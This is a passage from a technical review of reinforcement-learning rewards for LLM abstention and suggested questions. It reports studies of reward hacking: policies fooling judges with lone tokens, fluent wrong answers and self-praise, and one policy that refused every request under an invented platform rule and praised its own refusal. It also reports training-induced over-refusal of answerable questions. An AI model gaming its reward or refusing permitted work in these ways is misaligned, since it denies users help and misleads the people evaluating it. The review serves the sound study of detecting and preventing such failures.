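The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For a question with a 25% success rate, γ = 1 gives a reward of 0.75 for refusing, so the model should refuse. With γ = 0.2 the reward is 0.24, so refusing and answering are worth about the same. For a question with a 5% success rate, γ = 0.2 still gives a reward of 0.45 for refusing. During training, the method also lowers the reward for refusing when a batch contains more refusals than expected and raises it when there are too few.

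The next table gives averages over three sets of questions that take several facts to answer. "Fine-tuned first" means the model had already imitated 5,000 examples of searching.

| Starting point | Payment for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
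| Fine-tuned first | None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuned first | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuned first | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

AWA-RL prevented the collapse. In the fine-tuned model, it also reduced wrong answers about as much as the fixed reward did, while keeping the rate of correct answers four percentage points higher. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had worked for Shi and colleagues, but its effects were unpredictable here. When these questions made up 30% of the training data, the model trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions and the fine-tuned model refused only 1.8%.

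An outside test casts doubt on these results. Yang and colleagues ran the published AWA-RL model on 507 questions with the evidence hidden, and it never explicitly refused. In 59.6% of cases it tried to search a fifth time, although the limit was four. On standard tests it refused at most about 1% of questions, compared with 19.2% in the table. The cause might be the published weights, the instructions or the search set-up, so the method needs independent replication.

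### Teaching answers first and refusals second

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) trains models to read a set of documents and either answer with citations or say that the documents don't contain the answer. The training has two stages, and the first uses 300 answerable questions. A statement containing a correct answer gets 0.5, and its citation adds 0.5 if it supports the statement or subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't.

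The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a reward for handling refusals correctly. On an unanswerable question, a reply that closely matches a standard refusal earns up to 1. On an answerable question, any reply other than a refusal earns 0.5 plus its reward under the first-stage rules.

These numbers also imply a threshold for refusing. Suppose the model thinks the documents lack the answer with probability q. The expected reward for refusing is then about q. If the model could give one correct, well-cited statement when the documents do contain the answer, the expected reward for attempting an answer is 1.5 × (1 − q), so it should refuse when q is above 60%. If it expects to get nothing right even then, the expected reward for an attempt is only 0.5 × (1 − q), so it should refuse when q is above one-third.

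Using both stages worked much better than using either alone. On ExpertQA, a test outside the training data, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.5% of questions after the first stage alone, 97.7% after the second stage alone and 45.5% after both. The published scores imply that only about 31% of the questions were answerable, so even the model trained with both stages answered too many. Its score for refusing appropriately was 64, compared with about 27 for the model trained with the second stage alone.

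The reward failed with the standard version of the same model, which doesn't reason before answering. On the three question sets used for training, that model answered 1 to 4% of test questions before training and 100% after. Once every rollout contains an answer, GRPO has no refusals to reinforce, which may explain why the model didn't recover.

### Refusing questions that have answers

Supervised training can also cause excessive refusal. R-Tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" to training questions that it failed in every one of many attempts. Wei and colleagues trained such a model on CRAG and then gave it school maths problems. It refused 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-valued reward refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

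Sim and colleagues found something similar in a Llama model trained on GPT-4's responses. It answered only 46 of 1,000 questions in one test, although 207 were answerable, so it wrongly refused at least 161. Their reinforcement learning then raised the number answered to 177. However, some models trained with their method were overcautious in other ways, giving only one or two answers when the documents contained more, or refusing even after finding the evidence in their reasoning.

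Even a well-designed reward may not teach a model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions cleanly. Yang and colleagues' final Qwen model abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was hidden, but also on 27.8% when it was available. Among the standard test questions that the model declined, an agent that always answers got 77.9% wrong, so declining avoided many errors but also gave up correct answers to the other 22.1%.

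### When the format demands three suggestions

Alibaba's QualEQS cannot offer fewer than three suggestions. Sun and colleagues instruct the model to infer three probable questions even when the user's intention is unclear. Yin and colleagues describe a format reward at ByteDance that checks that the output contains exactly three suggestions. A model that has only one good question to suggest must therefore still produce two more.

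The QualEQS results suggest that the option to show fewer suggestions matters. In the final test, about 70 of the 500 sets (13.9%) contained at least one bad suggestion. Those sets contained about 141 bad suggestions in total, an average of two each, so showing one button instead of three might have been better in many of those conversations.

When a user's input is unsafe, ByteDance's model must output a fixed marker instead of suggesting questions, and any other output gets a large penalty. On 200 unsafe inputs, the share handled correctly rose from 75.5% with written instructions alone to 88.0% after fine-tuning and 90.5% after reinforcement learning. A model can evidently learn to offer no suggestions, but the test contained no safe inputs, so it couldn't show whether the model also declines when it shouldn't.

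The design that follows is the author's own reasoning, not a published method, and its examples use invented probabilities. Suppose the policy may offer up to three suggestions. Each one that passes every check earns 1, each one that fails costs c, and each empty place earns 0. The total is then divided by three. For one conversation, the policy's three best ideas have a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of passing. The expected rewards under this rule and two simpler ones are:

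| Rule | Offer one | Offer two | Offer three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the suggestions offered, failures earn 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Total divided by three, failures earn 0 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Total divided by three, failures cost 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Total divided by three, failures cost 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Averaging over the suggestions offered would teach the policy to show only its safest idea. Dividing the total by three, with no penalty for bad suggestions, would teach it to always offer three, because filler wouldn't lower the reward. With a penalty of c = 3, it should offer the first two ideas and drop the third, which is below the 75% threshold. A high penalty seems reasonable for suggestions because leaving one out does less harm than leaving a user's question unanswered. The user can still type a question without the suggestion.

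However, a high penalty could lead the policy to offer no suggestions. Only 53.2% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's suggestions passed Alibaba's checks, so with c = 3 the average suggestion would score 0.532 − 3 × 0.468, or about −0.87, while an empty place would score 0. An empty list is the same in every conversation, so the policy could learn to produce it long before it learned to reserve it for difficult conversations. Once all eight sets for an input were empty, every advantage would be zero, and the reward could not teach the policy to make suggestions again. Alibaba's very small KL penalty would do little to prevent this.

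The experiments on answers suggest some safeguards. A developer could require three suggestions at first and allow fewer only once most are good. After fine-tuning and one round of GRPO, 85.4% of Alibaba's suggestions passed, so the average reward per suggestion would be about +0.42 even with c = 3. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would keep small penalties small. The developer could also follow Zhang and colleagues and penalize an empty list in conversations where an earlier version of the policy usually found a good suggestion.

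Zhang and colleagues warn that this last safeguard, which bases the reward on past success, may make a model refuse more often on subjects it knows poorly, such as minority cultures. In a shop, people looking for unusual products might stop seeing suggestions, even though they may need the most help.

Another option is to keep asking for three suggestions and have the policy output its confidence in each. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for answers that combines correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At 80% confidence, the penalty is 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one. If the same reward were used for suggestions, the app could show only those above a chosen confidence. The policy could not earn more by withholding suggestions, and the shop could change the threshold without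 retraining the model.

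## How trained models exploit the reward

The most detailed public account of reward hacking in suggested questions comes from ByteDance. Yin and colleagues published examples of what the reward model for the system behind its assistant Cici had wrongly learned to prefer, and measured the effect of removing each safeguard. The full reward combines a model trained on clicks with rules and several other scores. Policies also learn to exploit judge models, though the best evidence for this comes from experiments on answers rather than suggested questions.

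### Predicting which suggestion a user will click

ByteDance trained its reward model on 950,000 pairs of clicked and ignored suggestions, collected over seven weeks. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each suggestion a single score and converts the difference into a probability:

probability that users prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of 1 point means that about 73% of users should prefer A. But clicks are noisy, and the same person might choose differently on another day. ByteDance's Gaussian Reward Model therefore gives each suggestion an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses how uncertain that score is. It divides the lead by a number that grows with the uncertainty:

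adjusted lead = (μ of A − μ of B) / √(1 + (π/8) × (σ² of A + σ² of B))

If A leads by 1 point and both standard deviations are 1, the probability falls from 73% to 68%. If both are 2, it falls to 62%.

The idea comes from the *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025). Yin and colleagues replaced its slow random sampling with the formula above. They also penalized values of σ far from 1, because without that penalty σ rose to about 15 and training became unstable. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted σ from the reward, so the policy gets a higher reward for suggestions whose scores are more certain.

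### A preference for stock phrases

Yin and colleagues then tested how the score changed when they reworded a suggestion:

| User's last request | Suggestion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| make 10 questions related to computer | Make it more specific to a particular type of computer. | 3.34 |
| | it more specific to a particular type of computer. | 2.56 |
| | Can you focus on a particular type of computer? | 0.14 |
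| Honesty definition for Grade 1 | Make it more specific. | 2.34 |
| | Make it more concrete. | 1.22 |
| | Make it more formal. | 2.31 |
| Oath in tagalog | Make it more formal. | 1.82 |

"Specific" and "concrete" mean nearly the same here, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the score difference of 1.12 implies that about 75% of users would prefer "specific". A sentence missing its verb scored far above a well-formed question asking for much the same thing. Generic requests such as "Make it more formal" scored well after unrelated messages. The paper attributes these faults to a standard reward model, so the scores may not come from the Gaussian version.

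Yin and colleagues found that these preferences reflect what Cici's users often click, so they are not simply mistakes. But a policy trained on them can raise its score by starting every suggestion with "Make it more". The researchers warn of this but don't report how often their trained policy did it.

### Staying close to familiar suggestions

ByteDance's main safeguard is a penalty on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The penalty uses its logarithm:

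log-perplexity = average over the tokens of −ln(probability of the token)

A suggestion's log-perplexity is 0.69 if the reference model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gives every token a probability of 0.01. The reference model generated the suggestions in the click data, so a suggestion with high log-perplexity is unlike anything the reward model has learned to score.

ByteDance's KL penalty measures drift from the policy just before each update, which keeps each step small but doesn't stop many small steps in one direction. The perplexity penalty, by contrast, always uses the same model as its reference.

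The full reward also includes rules on length, under which a suggestion loses credit for each word beyond 12 and gets none at 17. Other rules cover the number of suggestions, their language, the word overlap between them and the handling of unsafe inputs. A judge model rejects meaningless suggestions such as "Hello", and a general-purpose reward model called Skywork adds another score. Yin and colleagues set the initial weights by logistic regression on pairs of better and worse suggestions. They then adjusted the weights by hand, raising the weight of any score that fell during training and lowering that of any score that dominated.

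The test covered 100 conversations with three suggestions each. The next table shows how many more useful suggestions the system made than a model given only written instructions. OpenAI's o3-mini made the first ratings, and six people reviewed them.

| Version | Useful suggestions gained |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | +39 |
| Fine-tuning, then the full reward | +80 |
| Without the perplexity penalty | +40 |
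| Without the Gaussian reward model | +44 |
| Without the Skywork score | +59 |
| Without the diversity rule | +62 |
| Without the judge for meaningless suggestions | +73 |

Removing the perplexity penalty halved the gain, from +80 to +40. Fine-tuning alone had reached +39, so reinforcement learning without the penalty added almost nothing. The policy sometimes produced malformed strings that earned high rewards but were not usable suggestions. With only 100 conversations, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but a loss of 40 useful suggestions out of 300 is hard to explain by chance.

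This defence works against strange text but does little against a stock phrase or a plausible falsehood, because the reference model assigns both a fairly high probability. A question about a 5,000 mAh battery has about the same perplexity whether the phone's battery holds 5,000 mAh or 3,350. The penalty may also encourage bland questions, since common phrases have the lowest perplexity.

### When the policy changes, the reward model gets worse

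The Gaussian reward model picked the clicked suggestion in 67.7% of pairs collected four weeks after its training data. On suggestions from another policy in the same week, its accuracy fell to 59.0%, losing about half its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. Time doesn't explain the fall, because accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 67.8% in the four weeks after training.

To produce the other policy, ByteDance sampled 50 suggestions for each conversation, removed duplicates, and trained a model to imitate the three that the reward model scored highest. The new policy's suggestions may have been unlike those the reward model was trained on. Because the policy learned from suggestions that had all passed the same filter, the remaining differences between its outputs may also have been ones the reward model couldn't detect. In either case, optimizing against the reward model made its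 scores less informative.

Yin and colleagues also found that a confidence measure fell from 0.331 to 0.224 on the new policy's suggestions, and that the reward model was more accurate where confidence was high. These results don't show that subtracting σ steers the policy away from unfamiliar text, because the confidence measure depends on both σ and the gap between two average scores, while the reward subtracts only σ.

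In a seven-day live test, the full system raised the click-through rate by 34.03% over written instructions alone. Fine-tuning by itself raised it by 24.73%, and reinforcement learning added about 7.5% to the fine-tuned model's rate. The gain with the standard Bradley–Terry reward was 31.20%, so the Gaussian version's advantage is small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

None of these results shows whether the suggestions became more truthful or easier to answer. ByteDance's standard for human raters lists false or invented content and requests beyond the assistant's abilities as failures, but no published term in the reward checks for either. The judge model's instructions mention only meaningless suggestions. The Skywork score might catch some falsehoods indirectly, though it isn't designed to. A policy could learn to suggest "Make a video of this" if users clicked it, even though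 Cici couldn't make one. Human raters would count that as a failure, but the paper reports only the total number of useful suggestions, so readers can't tell whether such failures became more or less common.

### Duplicates and long suggestions

Two systems at the Chinese search company Baidu show trained policies exploiting click predictions in other ways. *From Prompting to Alignment* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a click predictor to choose better and worse sets of suggestions, then trained a model on the pairs with DPO. The sets with the most predicted clicks often contained near-identical suggestions, because popular suggestions resemble each other, so the team used a larger language model to remove the duplicates. The predictor also gave higher scores to longer suggestions.

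The same team measured the loss of variety in *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025). Training on predicted clicks raised the click-through rate by 60.2%, but a diversity score fell from 85.6 to 65.7. The researchers then discarded sets with little variety and added training pairs with similar predicted clicks but different diversity. Diversity recovered to 86.0, and the gain in click-through rate rose to 70.4%. Here the extra objective did not reduce clicks, probably because three different suggestions are more likely to include one the user wants.

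Baidu also retrains its click predictor as the policy changes. It gives a logged set of suggestions more weight, up to a limit, if the current policy is more likely to write that set than the original policy was. This keeps the training focused on the kind of suggestion the policy now writes. The reweighting can't help with a new way of exploiting the reward, because the logs don't yet show how users respond to suggestions that use it.

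ByteDance's rule for variety compares words, so "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials" count as quite different, although they express the same need. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen unit, gives this example and instead rewards suggestions for covering different user needs. Removing this reward lowered the share of needs covered from 0.91 to 0.71, according to human annotators. A standard measure of word overlap improved slightly, so it would not have revealed this drop.

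The Qwen unit combines clicks with a judge's verdict:

reward = 0.6 × (1 if the suggestion meets every rule, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × predicted probability of a click

Under these weights, a suggestion that breaks a rule can earn at most 0.4, and one that meets every rule earns at least 0.6, so click appeal cannot make up for a broken rule. Removing the judge's verdict from the reward lowered the share of suggestions that passed a panel of three models from 0.88 to 0.62, and people also rated the suggestions worse. This protection depends on the quality of both the rules and the judge. The published rules cover awkward wording and outdated or irrelevant content, but not whether the assistant can respond.

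### Which flaws in a judge a policy finds

Judge models can be tricked, although they assess content and so should be harder to trick than a click predictor. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many judges marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening such as "Solution", even when they had the right answer for comparison. The researchers trained more robust judges in response.

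A flaw is harmless during training if the policy never produces the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying two rates:

exposure = how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Researchers trained a small model on maths problems against seven judges. Patterns that could exploit a flaw in a judge appeared only 19 times in 174,760 of the model's natural outputs, too rarely for exploitation to start within a run, so the researchers planted 14 such patterns in the fine-tuning data. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

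A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how well it resisted exploitation. A judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy did so for 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage. If one of eight rollouts passes, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with about +0.38 for each passing rollout when seven pass. On a hard problem, a trick is often the only thing that earns a reward, so the update reinforces it strongly. Alibaba's QualEQS adds conversations in which some of its suggestions fail, which could strengthen the reinforcement of tricks there too.

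A developer could estimate before training how often the judge would reward suggestions that contain false details. Suppose 10% of a policy's suggestions contain a plausible but wrong specification, and the judge accepts 90% of these. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 90 would be rewarded with a wrong specification. If 1% contain an absurd price and the judge accepts 5% of those, the expected number rewarded is only 0.5. The plausible errors are the greater danger, but they will become more common only if they earn more reward than the policy's other suggestions. That can happen when an invented detail gets the judge to accept a suggestion that would otherwise be too vague to pass.

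### Fluent mistakes and self-praise

The policies in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) learned to write convincing wrong answers. Wang trained small models on school maths problems against judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A judge of suggestions without access to the catalogue is in a similar position. The table shows a policy with half a billion parameters before and after 150 training steps, measured on 200 problems kept out of training:

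| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Larger judges within a family were harder to exploit, but even the largest came to accept more answers without the policy becoming more accurate. That judge accepted an answer from a larger policy that was right at every step except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

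This small policy's accuracy also showed no detectable improvement when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so flat accuracy alone would not prove that it had exploited the judge. A policy three times the size gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy when rewarded for correct answers. When the 7-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward instead, the larger policy's accuracy ended where it began, even though the judge accepted more of its answers.

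Models can exploit a reward through style as well as content. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, the model Alibaba uses for suggestions, with a judge's normal score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as particular words or self-praise. They planted this known bias so that they could see when exploitation began. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. After that, the total reward kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell.

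Models began exploiting a feature sooner when it already tended to appear in good answers. For suggestions, such features probably include numbers and brand names, because good suggestions are often specific. A policy could learn to add a number as a sign of quality before it learned to choose a sensible one.

The damage showed up on some tests but not others. After training on health questions with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on a health test, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus. But in a separate experiment on following instructions, the self-praising model scored higher than the normally trained one (10.5 against 8.5) on Arena-Hard, a general test that another model judges. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gave higher scores for the same habits.

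### A policy that fooled the independent judge

Developers often check for such problems with a second, stronger judge that takes no part in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this check can fail. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and used those judges to train policies on general requests.

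Judges that gave a score without reasoning first were easy to exploit. Most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Giving a judge a checklist for each request raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policy trained with that judge still exploited it.

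One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, stopped helping users even though it was trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring. Such judges had seemed to solve the problem, because gpt-oss-120b also gave rising scores to the policies trained with them. The researchers read the outputs and found that this policy refused each request, invented a platform rule that forbade it, added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, and then praised the refusal as correct. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected.

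The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, a better result than Gemini 2.5 achieved. The policies trained from Qwen models didn't reach the same level, so the outcome also depends on the starting model. Newer judges may detect this trick, but training could produce others.

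This attack is less likely in suggestions because a button has little room for an invented platform policy, but that depends on software enforcing a length limit. Alibaba instructs its model to stay under 30 tokens, but the judge's published rules don't mention length, and Alibaba's training software allows outputs of up to 512 tokens. A hard limit on the length of each suggestion, applied before the judge evaluates it, would be a simple precaution.

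### What each suggestion reward invites

Most of the evidence above comes from click predictors or from tasks other than suggestions. The next table separates what researchers have observed from what is only a reasonable inference for suggestions:

| Reward | Likely exploit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks | Near-duplicates and longer suggestions | Observed in suggestions at Baidu |
| Predicted clicks | Stock phrases for every topic | Observed in ByteDance's reward model, inferred for its policy |
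| Judged answerability | Bland questions that suit any conversation | Inferred, though early question generators wrote stock questions |
| Executed answerability | Questions that the assistant answers with an invention | Inferred |
| Factuality | Vague questions with few details to check | Observed in long answers, inferred for suggestions |
| Information gain | Arbitrary budgets and features | Inferred from Alibaba's rules |

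Blandness and vagueness are the easiest exploits to prevent. QualEQS multiplies its marks, so a vague question such as "Can you recommend a router?" earns nothing, however safe it is. This gives the policy an incentive to add details that satisfy the rule for information gain, which accepts a budget only if it includes a number. Suppose a user writes "I want to buy a router" without mentioning money. "Do you have routers under 2,500 PHP?" should earn full marks because it is answerable, assumes nothing absurd and adds a detail. The budget is a guess with no basis in what the user wrote, but the judge has no rule that penalizes this.

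The policy could go further and suggest routers under 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500 PHP. The judge's published instructions contain no rule against three suggestions that differ only in price. Alibaba tells the policy to make each suggestion unique, but an instruction that isn't backed by a reward can lose its effect during training. Baidu saw duplicates appear when it optimized for clicks, so it makes sense to check for them here too.

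A separate score for variety would help, preferably one that compares the needs the questions address instead of their wording. The judge could also require any budget to come from the conversation, the user's profile or the range of prices in the shop. But each new score can also be exploited. A reward for variety could lead the policy off topic, much as Meta's reward for precision and detail led its model to discuss immigration law when asked about Leon Wildes.

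### Repairing the judge

When Sun and colleagues find new kinds of bad suggestions in live traffic, they can add examples to the judge's instructions in minutes, without new training data. This works best for faults that people can describe clearly, such as suggestions written from the assistant's point of view.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that these repairs don't generalize far beyond the examples. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the fake refusals, but the model still gave those refusals high scores. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a fixed rule in four runs, the policy exploited a different one in each. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions the developers tuned until it agreed with people on 80% of 15 cases. With the same instructions, it agreed with people on only 51.9% of the full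 set of 54.

A developer can avoid being misled in this way by leaving some of the bad suggestions out of the judge's instructions and testing the judge on those. If the judge catches only the examples in its instructions, the repair has failed. The developer also has to continue training after changing the judge, because a policy that has learned to exploit the old judge will keep doing so until training with the new reward makes that behavior less likely.

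### Checks from outside the reward

The judge that evaluates QualEQS uses the same rules and model family as the training judge. The Qwen unit combines votes from Gemini, Claude and Qwen-Max, which reduces the influence of any one family's biases, but Qwen-Max also supplied the training reward. The researchers therefore rely mainly on human comparisons and live clicks, and note that clicks don't measure satisfaction.

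A second judge is more useful if it has information the training judge lacked, such as the product catalogue or the assistant's replies to the suggestions.

Purchases are another check, because they depend on what happens after the click. Sun and colleagues report that QualEQS raised the number of orders by 8.47% and the value of sales by 12.81% compared with an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning. These gains make it unlikely that the policy had merely learned to exploit its judge. But they don't rule out arbitrary budgets. The two figures imply that the average order was worth about 4% more, which could mean that shoppers found better products or that the suggestions steered them towards more expensive ones.

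Human audits remain the most reliable way to find an unexpected trick, as the fake refusals show. They can be small. If 5% of suggestions use a trick, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditors should also read the suggestions with the highest rewards, where exploits tend to be more common, and repeat the audit during training, because some of the exploits above appeared only after hundreds of steps. They can spot a malformed string from the suggestion alone, but they need that day's catalogue and the assistant's actual reply to catch a false price or a missing feature.

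## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and settings

A policy can earn its reward without exploiting flaws in it and still be no better at anything the reward didn't measure. Nearly all the experiments on this question are about answering questions rather than suggesting them. They matter most for policies that reason or search before writing a suggestion, as QueryAgent-R1 does, because such a policy could learn to guess a good question and ignore the search results.

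### From correct answers to sound reasoning

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also titled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), compared ordinary models with counterparts that reason at length before answering. They used three tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong, HaluEval asks the model which of two answers is correct, and HalluQA is a Chinese test. The table gives the percentage of good responses, with a maths competition for comparison:

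| Model | Maths (AIME 2024) | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79.8 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 55.5 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and it was much better at maths than DeepSeek-V3 but less truthful. The model in the last row is weaker evidence because it learned by imitating R1's reasoning. Its HaluEval score of 11.6% is also suspiciously low, since guessing between two answers would give 50%. Many of its responses probably contained no readable choice.

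Li and Ng give three reasons why a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else might cause this. First, updates are noisy when correct answers are rare. The standard deviation of the update is √((1 − p)/p) times its average, where p is the chance of a correct answer. This factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. Second, the model has to keep its outputs varied to find the rare correct ones, and outputs that are more random contain more falsehoods. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never gets a reward, so it has no signal to change.

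The first and third arguments explain why a model might fail to become more truthful, but not why it would become less truthful. The second predicts more falsehoods, but it relies on Li and Ng's assumption that outputs must stay varied, which they don't derive from the reward. They also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. If a rollout reaches the right answer through a false step, training makes the false step more likely too.

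*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in small models that answer questions about a supplied text. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that agreed with the news article 67% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. That share rose to 39% when only the sentences that most affected the answer were counted. Training with GRPO on a reward for correct answers alone made the answers agree with the text more often but made the reasoning worse.

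False steps can also cause errors on other questions. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn false steps from correctly answered questions into new questions about the same articles. The model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them, but this figure overstates the usual risk because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time.

### Rewarding each step

Li and Ng's solution is Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). A small checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages and scores the sentence 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The rollout's reward is the answer score plus the average sentence score. GRPO converts this reward into an advantage, and FSPO then reverses the advantage for any sentence whose score has the opposite sign.

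If a rollout with an advantage of +0.8 contains a supported sentence, a remark such as "Wait" and a contradicted sentence, the first two keep +0.8 and the contradicted sentence gets −0.8. If the advantage were −0.8, the supported sentence would get +0.8 and the other two would get −0.8, so a supported sentence gets credit even when the final answer is wrong.

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions that require several facts and 8,000 maths problems:

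| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 |

These are large gains on tests that weren't part of the training data, but the table's baseline is no training at all. In a separate comparison on HaluEval and a maths test, FSPO beat GRPO with the answer reward alone and GRPO with the combined reward but no sign reversal, so assigning credit to the right sentences seems to matter. HaluEval accuracy was lower with 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions than with 2,000.

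FSPO did less well when Nie and colleagues tried it on smaller models. Their method, FaithRL, cuts the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and samples a new continuation from there, so training can compare two continuations of the same beginning. If the final answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one gets −1.

The sentence reward led to padding. When asked which of two films had the older director, one model kept restating who directed which film without comparing the directors' ages. Each restatement was true and earned a reward. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract 0.2 the first time a sentence closely repeats an earlier one, 0.4 the second time, and so on until repeats earn nothing.

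The next table gives averages over five sets of reading questions. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers that agree with the text, and F1 measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | 1.5B model: faithful | F1 | Qwen3-1.7B: faithful | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5 | 54.2 | 90.2 | 69.5 |
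| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.2 | 54.3 | – | – |

Without resampling, FaithRL's answers were hardly more faithful than the untrained model's, so most of its gain in faithfulness seems to come from comparing continuations rather than from the sentence scores. *FARCA* (2026), a later method that assigns credit more precisely, beat FaithRL by an average of about two points on hallucination tests.

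### Search agents that ignore what they find

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined agents trained to search using rewards for correct answers. The agents usually searched for what their reasoning said they needed, but they often made poor use of the results. On HotpotQA, a judge model rated the agent Search-R1 as using retrieved information properly 56% of the time. DeSA-7B was almost as accurate (42.4% against 43.3%) but used the information properly only 16% of the time. A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate than the original but used the information properly only 24% of the time. It often went straight to the next search without considering the documents it had just retrieved.

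The VERITAS method adds a reward of 0.05 when the reasoning uses the retrieved information and, in some versions, 0.02 when the answer appears in the reasoning that precedes it. Larger weights reduced accuracy, as did adding these rewards from the start, so VERITAS begins by rewarding correctness alone and phases in the others later.

With the first of these rewards, the score for using retrieved information rose by about 14 points on the two question sets used in training and by about 7 on the other five. On 2Wiki, one of those five, it rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%, although it reached 59.5% when the reward applied from the start. These gains need confirmation, because the same model supplied the reward and measured the results. Exact-match accuracy, which doesn't depend on that model, rose from 43.1% to 44.7%.

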